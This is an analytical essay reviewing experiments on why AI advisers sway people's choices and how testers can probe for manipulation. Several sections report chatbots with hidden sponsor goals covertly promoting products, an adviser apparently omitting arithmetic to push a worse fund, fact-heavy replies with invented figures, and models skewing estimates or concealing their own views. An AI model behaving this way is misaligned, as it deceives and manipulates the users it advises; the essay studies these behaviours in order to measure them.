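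A comparison with a chatbot that has no goal helps with the second problem. In the simulated conversations, Akbulut and colleagues included a version that only helped the user decide, and 1.9% of its replies contained a cue. Giving the chatbot a side to argue for raised this to 22.3%, even without instructions to manipulate. Honest mistakes and innocent remarks should be about as common in both versions, unless arguing for a side makes them more likely. The rise is therefore much better evidence of attempted manipulation than the 22.3% alone.

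Developers who train models to lower the count may also teach them to steer people in ways that the judge doesn't recognise. And if blunt guilt appeals put people off, as O'Keefe's work suggests, removing them could make a chatbot with a hidden goal more persuasive. That isn't a reason to leave the guilt trips in, but developers who remove them should measure the chatbot's influence again afterwards.

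## What explains an AI adviser's influence: bias, information or trust in advice

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, AI advisers changed people's choices and opinions by anywhere from 1 to more than 70 percentage points. Most of the researchers wanted to measure the influence rather than find its cause, and their results usually fit several explanations.

| Account | Why the person goes along | What should weaken the influence |
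|---|---|---|
| A named bias | The order or wording of the reply shifts the choice | Giving the same facts and advice in a different order or wording |
| New information | The adviser tells the person something relevant | Giving the person the same facts beforehand |
| Reasonable deference | The adviser probably knows better | Learning that the adviser is often wrong or has a stake |
| Saved effort | Checking costs more than it is worth | Higher stakes, or easier checking |
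| Selective presentation | The person weighs the case sensibly but hears only one side | Hearing the best case for the other side |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a user who follows a good adviser because checking would take an hour is both saving effort and deferring reasonably.

### Weight on advice

Psychologists who study advice usually ask people for an estimate, show them somebody else's, and let them revise their own. Weight on advice is the share of the distance that they move:

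weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose an employee plans to put 6% of her salary into a pension, hears an adviser suggest 15%, and settles on 9%. Her weight on advice is (9 − 6) / (15 − 6), or about 0.33. It would be 0 if she ignored the adviser and 1 if she adopted the 15%.

A 2022 meta-analysis by Phoebe Bailey and others, covering 129 datasets and about 17,300 people, found that people move an average of 0.39 of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's. If the adviser is as accurate as the person and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5, so people typically give advice slightly too little weight. This adds little error, because a weight of 0.39 leaves an expected squared error of 0.61² + 0.39², or 52% of what it would be without advice, compared with 50% at best.

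Jack Soll and Richard Larrick reported in 2009 that many people either keep their own estimate or adopt the adviser's outright. An average weight on advice of 0.39 could therefore come from 39 people in 100 who copy the advice and 61 who ignore it.

How much people rely on an algorithm's advice varies with who they are and whether they have seen it make mistakes. In a 2019 experiment by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and then saw a second estimate. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward it if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought the same number came from other people. But national security professionals in the same project relied on algorithms less than lay people did. Berkeley Dietvorst and others found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often switched to a less accurate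 human forecaster. In all of these studies the advice was a single number, whereas a chatbot can also argue for its answer.

Many trials of AI advisers use a choice between two options, where nobody can move part of the way. A similar quantity still exists. Suppose a share *p* of people would choose A without advice, and a share *w* of those who disagree with the adviser go along with it anyway. Then

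P(A when the adviser favours A) = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *w*, and P(A when the adviser favours B) = *p* × (1 − *w*).

Supporters of randomisation measure influence by this difference, which is *w* whatever *p* is. So the gap between the results of two opposite pushes can be read as the share of people who give way among those who would otherwise have disagreed, provided they give way equally often in both directions.

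We cannot infer a cause from either number. An employee could reach 0.33 because the 15% anchored her, because the adviser explained tax relief, or because she wanted to finish the form.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, or over-reliance on automated advice, can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. But if the researchers chose those six by their unaided scores, some of the drop may reflect luck in those scores.

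Automation bias is an incomplete explanation, because we can't say that a reader relied on the tool too much without knowing how much reliance would have been right. A reader who follows a tool that is right 95% of the time will sometimes follow it into an error without being biased. Herdağdelen and colleagues also point out that researchers studying over-reliance usually assume each decision has a correct answer. Many of the decisions people now take to AI systems have no correct answer.

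### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

People who hand work to an AI agent usually assume they still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). To test this, Herdağdelen and colleagues recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to extend or end it.

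In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), analysts faced four decisions before reaching a final recommendation, each with two defensible options: whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, how to compare farms, which farms to cover, and whether big farms should count for more. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which side the AI agent would favour. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other side.

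*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, reports that experts went with the agent's side on 86% of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. When experts had already taken a side and the agent then disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make an option their final recommendation when the agent favoured it (p = 0.069), but this result is compatible with both no effect and a large one. With 50 people split into two groups, a simple comparison has a standard error of about 14 points, so the trial could reliably detect only a true effect of nearly 40 points or more.

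The agent may have influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, a rule using only the sides the agent was randomly assigned on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Some of this accuracy may be due to chance, because the four assignments have 16 possible combinations and there were only 50 people. Indirect influence is still plausible, because an analyst who lets the agent choose the outcome measure and the method lets it largely determine the estimate on which she bases her advice.

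KIberblick also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This hardly matters for the 86% result, which would be about five standard errors from chance even if each analyst's four decisions counted as a single observation. An early look at the data would matter much more for the borderline results.

When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. He is probably right, but the 85% who didn't mention the agent may still have been aware of its influence. Someone explaining why she measured yield per hectare will normally give a reason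 for using that measure, not say who suggested it. An older experiment, in which researchers manipulated the listing prices shown to real estate agents, gives better evidence of unawareness. According to The Transmitter, the prices swayed the real estate agents as much as they swayed students, but the students admitted it and the real estate agents mostly denied it.

### Which accounts fit the analysts

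Because the coin flips made the agent argue for each option about half the time, the analysts can't simply have happened to agree with it or have been converging on a correct answer.

KIberblick interprets the result as anchoring, because on 77% of decisions the agent stated its side before the analyst took one. Most of these decisions had no number in them, so this would have to be a looser effect of hearing one proposal first. That effect can't fully explain the result, because analysts who had already taken a side still switched most of the time when the agent disagreed. To measure the effect of speaking first, the researchers would have to randomise whether the agent or the analyst speaks first.

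Reasonable deference is a better explanation. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, says that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. An analyst who has watched the agent write clean code has some reason to trust its other suggestions, though skill at coding is weak evidence of good judgment about farms. Both options were also defensible, so she risked little by following its suggestion.

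The results are also consistent with people relying on AI to save effort. The median analysis took 65 minutes with AI and 90 without, and on 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a similar pattern among 20 professionals who used an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Delegation was not randomly assigned, so those who delegated more may simply have known less.

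The agent also presented its case selectively, rarely explaining why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. The trial did not test an agent that had to give the best argument for both sides while still stating its preference. If such an agent lost most of its influence, that would support selective presentation over deference as the explanation.

The researchers tested only one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not the field. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less. Experience and trust in AI didn't reliably change how far people followed the agent, but with 50 people the study could detect only a very large difference. Even an agent without secret instructions isn't neutral. The one the researchers ran chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

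### A choice with a right answer

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a decision in which one option was definitely better. Each investor first decided how much of a periodic income of 100 units to put into an index fund. They then picked one of two providers that tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. If somebody invests *x* per period, the final value is proportional to

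(*x* − 2) × 0.91 with A, and (*x* − 6) × 0.97 with B.

Fund A is better up to 66 units, and fund B is better from 67. At 100 units, A's formula gives 89.2 and B's gives 91.2. The index multiplies both by the same amount, so risk preference can't justify choosing the worse fund.

Some investors chose alone, and 64% of them picked the better fund. A second group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which promoted a randomly chosen fund. A third group talked to the same chatbot but heard that it came from their bank, which would get a bonus depending on their choice. Each investor in a fourth group talked to another participant, who earned a £2.50 commission if the investor picked a particular fund.

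| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% | 53 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% | 55 |
| Another participant | 80% | 49% | 31 |

Greubel and colleagues had predicted that disclosing the bank's interest would weaken the chatbot's influence, but the disclosure made no measurable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the 95% confidence interval for the disclosure's effect ran from 7 points fewer correct choices to about 9 points more, so a modest benefit is still possible.

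The disclosure also didn't tell investors which fund earned the bank its bonus, or how big the bonus was. The same condition presented the chatbot as their bank's, so trust in banks may have offset any suspicion the disclosure raised. Herweg says in the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) that transparency about the use of AI is not enough. The experiment supports this claim for vague notices, but a specific warning that "the bank earns more if you choose Provider A" could work much better.

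### Did the chatbot exploit a bias?

Investors seem to have been biased before anyone advised them. The University of Bayreuth reports that without advice, 28% of people who invested small amounts chose the better fund, compared with 87% of those who invested large amounts. Fund A was better for small amounts and fund B for large ones, so most people in both groups chose B (72% and 87%). Most people apparently noticed that 3% is less than 9% and paid little attention to the other fee.

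The chatbot was effective even when it argued against this shortcut, which a manipulative adviser could have exploited. Good advice raised the share of small investors who chose A from 28% to 74%. Misleading advice cut the share of large investors who chose B from 87% to below 50%. In both cases the chatbot was promoting the fund that looked worse at first glance, so its influence can't have depended on exploiting this bias, though it may have exploited others.

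The university describes the large investors as financially capable people whom the AI talked out of a correct choice. They did score higher on financial literacy, but some of them were probably right only because the shortcut happened to favour B.

Pure obedience doesn't explain the results either. Of the 36% who would have chosen badly alone, the neutral chatbot persuaded about 65% when it promoted the better fund. Of the 64% who would have chosen well, it persuaded only 46% when it promoted the worse one. For human advisers, the figures were 45% and 23%. People either checked some of what they heard or had firmer reasons when their own choice was right.

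Participants had little incentive to check carefully. With the experiment's average returns, somebody who invested the full 100 units lost about 22 units, or 6 pence, by choosing the wrong fund. The largest average loss from a mistake, for any amount invested, was about 9 pence. At those stakes, it is sensible to follow a confident adviser to avoid doing the arithmetic, but people might not do the same with a real pension.

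The chatbot had no information about the funds that the investors couldn't see, but it could add the calculation. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. A complete calculation would have undermined the case for the worse fund, so when the chatbot argued for that fund, it probably left something out or got something wrong.

To explain why the chatbot beat the human advisers, Greubel and colleagues compared the transcripts. Both kinds of adviser used similar arguments and made clear recommendations about equally often. The chatbot wrote longer, more analytical replies, but such features accounted for little of the gap. The persuasiveness scores that GPT-5 mini assigned to each conversation accounted for much more. These scores don't explain very much, because GPT-5 mini had also written the AI's side, and a conversation in which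 the investor ends by agreeing will look persuasive whatever caused the agreement.

### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways. The chatbots in the study ran on five leading models, and the results were similar for each.

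| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

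This design comes closer than most to isolating the effect of a nudge. When the chatbot showed a sponsored book first but said nothing special about it, the share of people who chose a sponsored book was only a few points above the 20% expected by chance. When the chatbot also argued for the book, the share rose by another 34 points. Position and the mere fact of talking to a chatbot therefore explain little of the influence.

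The labels reduced the chatbot's influence by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The reduction should have been much larger if people had followed the chatbot because they thought it was impartial. However, the margin of error includes a reduction of up to about 12 points, and the two groups took part some weeks apart, so the comparison isn't strictly randomised. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's enthusiasm. Readers may also have trusted the chatbot's knowledge of books while knowing that somebody was paying for the praise.

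Participants' later choices give some sign of misplaced trust. They could swap their book for a $1 bonus, and could decide again after learning which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book then fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot promoted books, compared with about 1 point in the search group.

The transcripts fit selective presentation well. The openly promotional chatbot added caveats to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 percentage points more often. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer. Playing down the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored book did. As with the manipulative cues, this is only a correlation, because the chatbot chose its own tactics.

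The instruction to hide the promotion provides slightly better evidence, because the researchers controlled what changed. The difference in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and the chatbot's influence fell by about 20 points. But the chatbot also personalised its pitch less and praised the sponsored books at less length, so it is unclear which change reduced its influence.

People's choices look more like indifference than the real conviction that Salvi and colleagues argue the chatbot created. Their evidence is that people in every group were about equally likely to keep the book, but only 30% to 39% did, and the rest preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. Sponsored books were a random selection from the search results, so they should have suited readers as well as the others. A reader who doesn't much mind which of five suitable novels she gets loses nothing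 by taking the one the chatbot promotes.

### Suggestions that finish people's sentences

Sterling Williams-Ceci and others studied a writing assistant that suggests how to complete a sentence. In two preregistered experiments, 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty while the assistant made suggestions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards that side. Most of them hadn't noticed that the suggestions were biased, and warning them beforehand or telling them afterwards didn't reduce the effect.

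The researchers also showed some participants similar suggestions presented as ordinary text. This moved attitudes less than the writing assistant did, so the information in the suggestions can't be the whole explanation. Few other experiments on AI influence include this kind of comparison.

It is less clear what the interactive version adds. People may read a suggestion more closely when they have to accept or reject it. They may also accept one to save typing, and then find they have written an argument for a view they didn't hold.

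The traditional explanation for the second possibility is cognitive dissonance, the idea that people change their attitudes to match what they have freely done. David Vaidis and others tested it in 39 laboratories and reported in 2024 that students who wrote an essay against their own interests became more favourable to the position they argued for. But their attitudes changed no more when the experimenter stressed that they were free to refuse, the condition that should have produced dissonance. So writing for a side can shift attitudes, but the largest test of cognitive dissonance did not support it as the explanation.

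The warnings could have failed even if no automatic bias was at work. A good argument in a suggestion is still good when the reader knows that the assistant is one-sided. A warning should help most when people were relying on the assistant to be neutral, and someone who never wondered whether it was neutral was hardly relying on that.

### Facts, and claims that sound like facts

The best evidence for the information account comes from politics. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and others published three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Models instructed to fill their replies with facts and evidence were about 27% more persuasive than models given a basic instruction to persuade. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that chatbots persuade by finding each person's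 psychological weaknesses.

The instruction to use facts was randomly assigned, so it did cause the extra persuasion. The reason is less clear, because a reply full of figures also makes the model look competent, and people may defer to that without weighing the figures. The figures were also often wrong. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% under this instruction. So even if information explains the persuasion, users don't necessarily end up well informed. An invented statistic can deceive a person who reasons carefully and shows no cognitive bias.

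The same problem affects the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which an adviser with a hidden goal steered people towards inferior options. According to Nonalgorithmic, one type of inferior option was a nonexistent product. If an adviser persuades somebody to want such a product, false information is a simpler explanation than a bias.

Researchers could test whether people are persuaded by facts or by the appearance of facts by giving everyone equally dense replies and varying whether the figures support the conclusion. If irrelevant figures persuaded people almost as well, deference to apparent expertise would be a better explanation than the information itself.

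In June 2026, Hackenburg and others reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results show that the influence extends to what people do with their own money. They provide little evidence about the cause, since an AI differs from a canvasser in knowledge, speed, patience and wording all at once.

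### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Yamil Velez, Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested whether a chatbot's influence builds up through repeated exposure that people don't notice. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

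This result counts against accounts in which influence works best when nobody notices it. For example, repetition makes claims seem truer, and that effect is well replicated, but it apparently had little influence here. The result fits the information account better, because an open conversation lets the chatbot present a whole case and answer objections.

The main uncertainty is how much covert argument users saw. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If the typical user saw only a few sentences of argument in eight weeks, the experiment shows that such opportunities are rare, but not that covert arguments are weak when they occur. In the analysts' trial and the bookshop, by contrast, every participant had to discuss what the AI was trying to influence. They also had to make a decision about it that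 day, and few of them had a settled opinion on it.

### Are the known biases large enough?

A bias can explain an adviser's influence only if its effect is large enough to account for it. We can roughly compare the trials by converting each result into the share of people who went along, among those who would otherwise have disagreed.

| Influence | Share who gave way |
|---|---|
| AI agent on the analysts' decisions | 72% |
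| Neutral chatbot on fund choices | 53% |
| Promotional chatbot on book choices, compared with the neutral one | 47% |
| Human adviser on fund choices | 31% |
| Average default in a yes-or-no choice | 27% |
| The disease problem in its large replication | about 29% |

The human adviser's effect was about the size of an average default effect or a strong framing effect, and somewhat below the 39% that would correspond to the typical weight on advice. The AI advisers' effects were larger than all three. A single bias of ordinary size is therefore too small to explain them, but several biases together, or one unusually strong one, might be enough. Default effects vary widely, so a strong one could match the neutral chatbot's effect on fund choices, but few are likely to match the agent's effect on the analysts.

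Nearly any of the biases that replicate could produce a shift of 1 point, but that doesn't mean one of them caused the shift in the eight-week experiment.

Of the named biases, a default effect is still the most plausible explanation for the analysts' choices. If the agent coded its preferred option unless somebody objected, an analyst who wanted the other option had to interrupt the agent and wait for new results. Effort, implied endorsement and attachment to finished work would all favour the agent's choice. The researchers could test this by having the agent code both options before stating a preference. If analysts still chose its preferred option 86% of the time, the default would not be the reason.

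## Turning a replicated effect into a usable probe

Anchoring, framing and defaults all change what people choose, but a tester can't just put a chatbot in one of the original experiments. In those experiments, researchers picked the number or the wording and knew it was arbitrary. An AI adviser picks its own, possibly for good reasons, and talks to people who came for advice.

### What a probe needs

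The tester needs a baseline from the same medium and the same kind of people, because the size of an effect can change with either. Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, had 273 people estimate teams' chances of winning matches at the 2024 Olympics. For some matches, the researchers showed them a figure that was slightly too high or too low, supposedly from an AI or a human expert. The high figures were about 15 points above the low ones, and they raised estimates by 6.7 points in field hockey, 4.2 in football and 3.0 in handball. The researchers didn't test whether the sports really differed, but a tester who took a baseline from handball could easily have underestimated the effect in hockey by a factor of two. Akbulut and colleagues had similar trouble applying results from one country to another.

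The tester should also write down the expected direction before collecting data. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) gives an example from framing. Earlier researchers had people rate the gain and loss versions of a problem on a six-point scale, and counted any difference between the two ratings as bias. Someone answering at random would score about 1.9 on average and seem quite easy to sway. Berthet counts only differences in the direction that prospect theory predicts, so random answers average out to zero.

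Analysts make many other choices that can change a result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation that tested whether language models are themselves prone to anchoring. It combined different models, prompts, anchors, questions and outlier rules into 2,430 versions of the test, and the conclusions differed between versions. A tester who chose a version after seeing the results could have reported whichever conclusion they preferred.

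A probe needs more than one question, because any question can have quirks. In Chandrashekar and others' replication of an experiment on defaults, an awkwardly placed "NOT" seems to have changed most people's answers. With 20 scenarios, one bad item has little effect on the overall result.

The fourth requirement is a control that removes the adviser's information but keeps the number or wording. Otherwise the tester will count sensible use of advice as bias. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, ran four experiments that presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. The arbitrary anchors influenced people's answers, but less than the advice did.

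Finally, the tester must be able to tell whether the user ended up worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping agent that handled 40 simulated purchases. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of them. When the agent asked the shopper neutral questions, the sponsored product sold in exactly those 16 cases. When it asked a question designed to favour the sponsor, the product sold in 28, and the 12 extra sales all left the shopper worse off. The same rise in sales would have served shoppers well if the sponsored product had been the best choice in all 28 cases.

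### Why an honest adviser moves people too

Wunderlich and colleagues call the movement in their experiment an anchoring effect. Averaged over the three sports, people's estimates moved 4.75 points for a gap of about 15 points, or about a third of the way. But the researchers made the figures by distorting forecasts that were more accurate than the estimates of people who saw no figure, so moving partway towards a distorted figure may still have improved people's estimates. The researchers told no group that the figure was meaningless, so the experiment can't distinguish bias from reasonable use of a forecast.

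What people said about the figures doesn't settle whether they were anchored, either. About half said that neither the AI's figures nor the expert's had helped, yet their estimates moved by 2.7 points. They may have been anchored, or they may have used the figures and forgotten.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, makes a similar complaint about a 2022 study by Charvi Rastogi and others, in which workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told workers that an AI was 85% accurate, chose training examples that supported this, and then gave them predictions that were right much less often. Collins argues that people who followed the bad predictions were acting sensibly on what they had been told. He also noticed that every change that made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so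 their overall accuracy stayed about the same. A developer who trained an adviser only to influence people less would probably face the same trade-off.

Since employees may respond identically to an honest "15%" and a crooked one, evidence of manipulation has to come from the adviser's own behaviour.

### Reversing the adviser's interest

A tester can get that evidence without any human participants:

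1. Tell the AI, in instructions the user can't see, that the pension provider earns more when employees contribute more.
2. Give it two truthful ways to open the conversation. It can mention that many financial planners suggest 15%, or it can explain tax relief without a figure.
3. Run the same conversations again, but tell the AI that the provider earns more when employees contribute less.
4. Compare how often it opens with 15%.

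Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI opens with 15% in 140 of 200 conversations when the provider profits from high contributions, and in 40 of 200 when it profits from low ones. The gap is 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 points. An adviser that always opens with 15% as a prudent figure would have a gap of zero, even though it would influence its users just as much. Since both openings are true, lying can't explain the gap. The same method works for frames (the survival rate or the death rate) and for defaults (which fund the AI preselects).

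Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, ran a test of this kind. They asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it wasn't. In the other half of the runs, the causes swapped places but the threshold stayed the same. If *p* is the share of estimates that landed on the good side, then

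bias = 2 × (*p* − 0.5).

The bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so roughly 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. GPT-5.6's bias was 0.16. The models might also have been anchoring on the threshold, but that would pull the estimates the same way in both halves and so cancel out.

The models' answers in this task may have been sycophantic, since the user could have seemed to want the good cause to win. Betley and colleagues checked this with a version in which the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would choose the charity. Claude models still favoured the user, though by less, so sycophancy may account for some of the original result.

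A bias of zero is also hard to interpret, because a model with no preference about which cause gets the money has no reason to skew its estimate. The tester can partly solve this by assigning the model an interest, as in the pension test. The tester can then check that the model is able to favour either side by openly asking it to.

However, an assigned interest shows what an adviser would do if somebody gave it that interest. It doesn't show what the adviser already wants. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, first made six models pick a side on each of 220 contested questions, then had users bring them the same questions while leaning one way or the other. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to how far it supported the adviser's own side. If *s*₁ is the score when the user agrees with the adviser and *s*₂ the score when the user disagrees,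 then

influence of the model's own view = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2, and influence of the user's view = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / 2.

When users asked for the best argument for a given side, all six models argued for either side almost equally well. But when they asked for help thinking a question through, the models' own views showed in the replies. Replies attacked the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time if the model had picked the other side, and 16% if it had picked the same one. In 85% of the replies that criticised the user's position, the model didn't mention having a view.

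Pradhan and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both declined to reach a verdict in about 88% of their replies on public policy. But when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of those questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Muse had strong views that its replies left out, while Sonnet mostly had none.

Varying the size of the model's interest makes the evidence stronger. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) showed models a number between 0 and 1 and rewarded them for getting a receiver to choose a number higher by *b*. When *b* was zero, the models reported the number exactly. As *b* rose to 0.12, they mostly reported the true number plus *b*. Whether the prompt stressed honesty or payoff made almost no difference. Because the prompt spelled out the reward, the result doesn't show how often models exaggerate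 in ordinary use.

Testers should also read some of the replies themselves, because automatic scoring can go wrong. At one point the paper's scoring program read the message "Interval 7" as the number 7, and this and similar mistakes reversed the central finding.

### The pension test in three versions

To find out why employees move, a tester can randomly assign them to three versions of the pension chat. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose individual contributions have a standard deviation of 4% of salary.

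| Version | What the adviser adds to the same explanation of pensions | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| No figure | Nothing | 6.0% |
| Irrelevant figure | "A computer drew 15 at random. Would you pay more or less than 15%?" | 6.4% |
| Advice | "I suggest 15%. Would you pay more or less than 15%?" | 8.0% |

The second group has no reason to treat the 15% as informative, so the difference between the first two groups estimates anchoring. The third group sees the same number but has a reason to trust it, so the difference between the last two groups estimates deference. The usual formula, 15.7 / d², gives the number of people needed per group for each comparison.

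| Comparison | Estimates | Difference (% of salary) | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant figure minus no figure | Anchoring | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1,570 |
| Advice minus irrelevant figure | Deference | 1.6 | 0.4 | about 100 |
| Advice minus no figure | Both together | 2.0 | 0.5 | about 63 |

Testing whether the advice works takes about 130 people, but estimating how much of the effect is due to anchoring takes more than 3,000. With 100 people per group, the confidence interval for anchoring would run from −0.7 to 1.5, so anchoring could account for anywhere from none to three quarters of the total effect.

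Testing each person on several items would reduce the number of people needed. If each employee made five comparable decisions and the answers correlated at 0.2 with one another, averaging them would cut the variance to (1 + 4 × 0.2) / 5, or 36% of the variance of a single answer. The anchoring comparison would then need about 565 people per group, provided the anchor worked equally well on all five decisions.

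The subtraction assumes that employees believe the number is random, which is more likely if they draw it themselves. It also assumes that anchoring is equally strong whether or not people take the number seriously. If people think longer about a number they trust, some of the 1.6 is due to anchoring.

Asking employees for their own figure first and then measuring how far they move from it would change the result. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports an experiment in which trainee teachers who answered before seeing an AI's recommendation were harder to mislead. Getting the baseline from a separate group avoids this problem and avoids giving people a second anchor.

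So far the test can't show whether 8% is worse for anyone than 6%. The tester could give participants imaginary finances and pay them a bonus for choosing well. Half could have expensive credit-card debt and an employer who matches contributions only up to 6%, so that paying in more would be a mistake. The other half could have no debt and very little saved, so that 15% would suit them. An anchor should raise contributions in both halves, while good advice should raise them only in the second.

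Multiplying the results of the two tests gives an estimate of how much the provider's interest affects contributions. Suppose reversing that interest changes the share of conversations in which the adviser opens with 15% by 50 percentage points, and hearing that opening raises contributions by 2% of salary. Reversing the interest then changes the average contribution by 0.5 × 2, or 1% of salary, which is £300 a year for someone who earns £30,000. The calculation assumes that the adviser changes only its opening, which a tester could check by letting employees talk to both versions.

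### Effects that everyone shows

Individual anchoring scores are too noisy to show which users an adviser targets, and the same goes for many other effects that replicate well. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain that psychologists use "reliable" in two senses. An effect is reliable in an experiment if it nearly always turns up. A measure of individuals is reliable if it puts people in the same order each time. Leaving aside changes between sessions that affect everybody,

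reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance).

When an effect varies little from person to person, it is easier to reproduce in experiments but harder to use for measuring differences between people. Suppose an anchor raises people's estimates by 10 units on average, the true effect has a standard deviation of 1 across people, and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 5. More than 97% of people would show a shift in the expected direction, but the reliability would be 1 / (1 + 25), or about 0.04, and a second test would rank people in a nearly unrelated order. If the true effect had a standard deviation of 10 instead, the reliability would be 0.8, but only about 81% of people would show the expected shift.

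The Stroop effect, a standard example, appeared in every laboratory of one large replication project, but *Reliability and statistical power* reports that people's scores often correlate poorly across two tests.

Combining many biases into one score hasn't worked well either. Berthet reports that an average over 15 classic tasks, with one item each, had a reliability of 0.48, and that two forms of a 13-task test had reliabilities of only 0.37 and 0.23. Scales with several items for a single bias or skill were more reliable, at 0.54 to 0.77. Berthet lists anchoring among the reliably measurable biases, but according to Röseler and colleagues, the reliable tasks measured advice-taking instead.

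Low reliability also makes differences between groups harder to detect. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, show that the observed d is the true d multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Suppose older users are more prone to anchoring than younger ones, with a true d of 0.3, and the tester scores them on six anchoring questions, which would typically give a reliability of 0.46. The observed d would be about 0.2, and the tester would need about 380 people per group instead of 175. In a randomised test like the pension one, noise widens the spread of answers without biasing the difference in percentage points. The invented standard deviation of 4 already includes that noise, so the group sizes need no correction for it.

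### Simulated users

A language model given a short description of a person can play the employee, which costs far less than recruiting one. This is often enough for the reversed-interest test, because the tester scores only what the adviser does. Google DeepMind's chatbot used more manipulative cues with simulated users than with real ones. But if the same simulated users appear in both halves of the test, the gap between the halves should still show whether the adviser follows its interest, though perhaps not how large the gap would be with real employees.

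Using simulated users to measure how far people move is much riskier. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes the best evidence in favour, a study in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 preregistered survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.94 with the real effects, so GPT-4 was good at telling large effects from small ones. But the correlation would have been just as high if every prediction had been three times too large, so a tester can't rely on it to tell whether d is 0.1 or 0.3.

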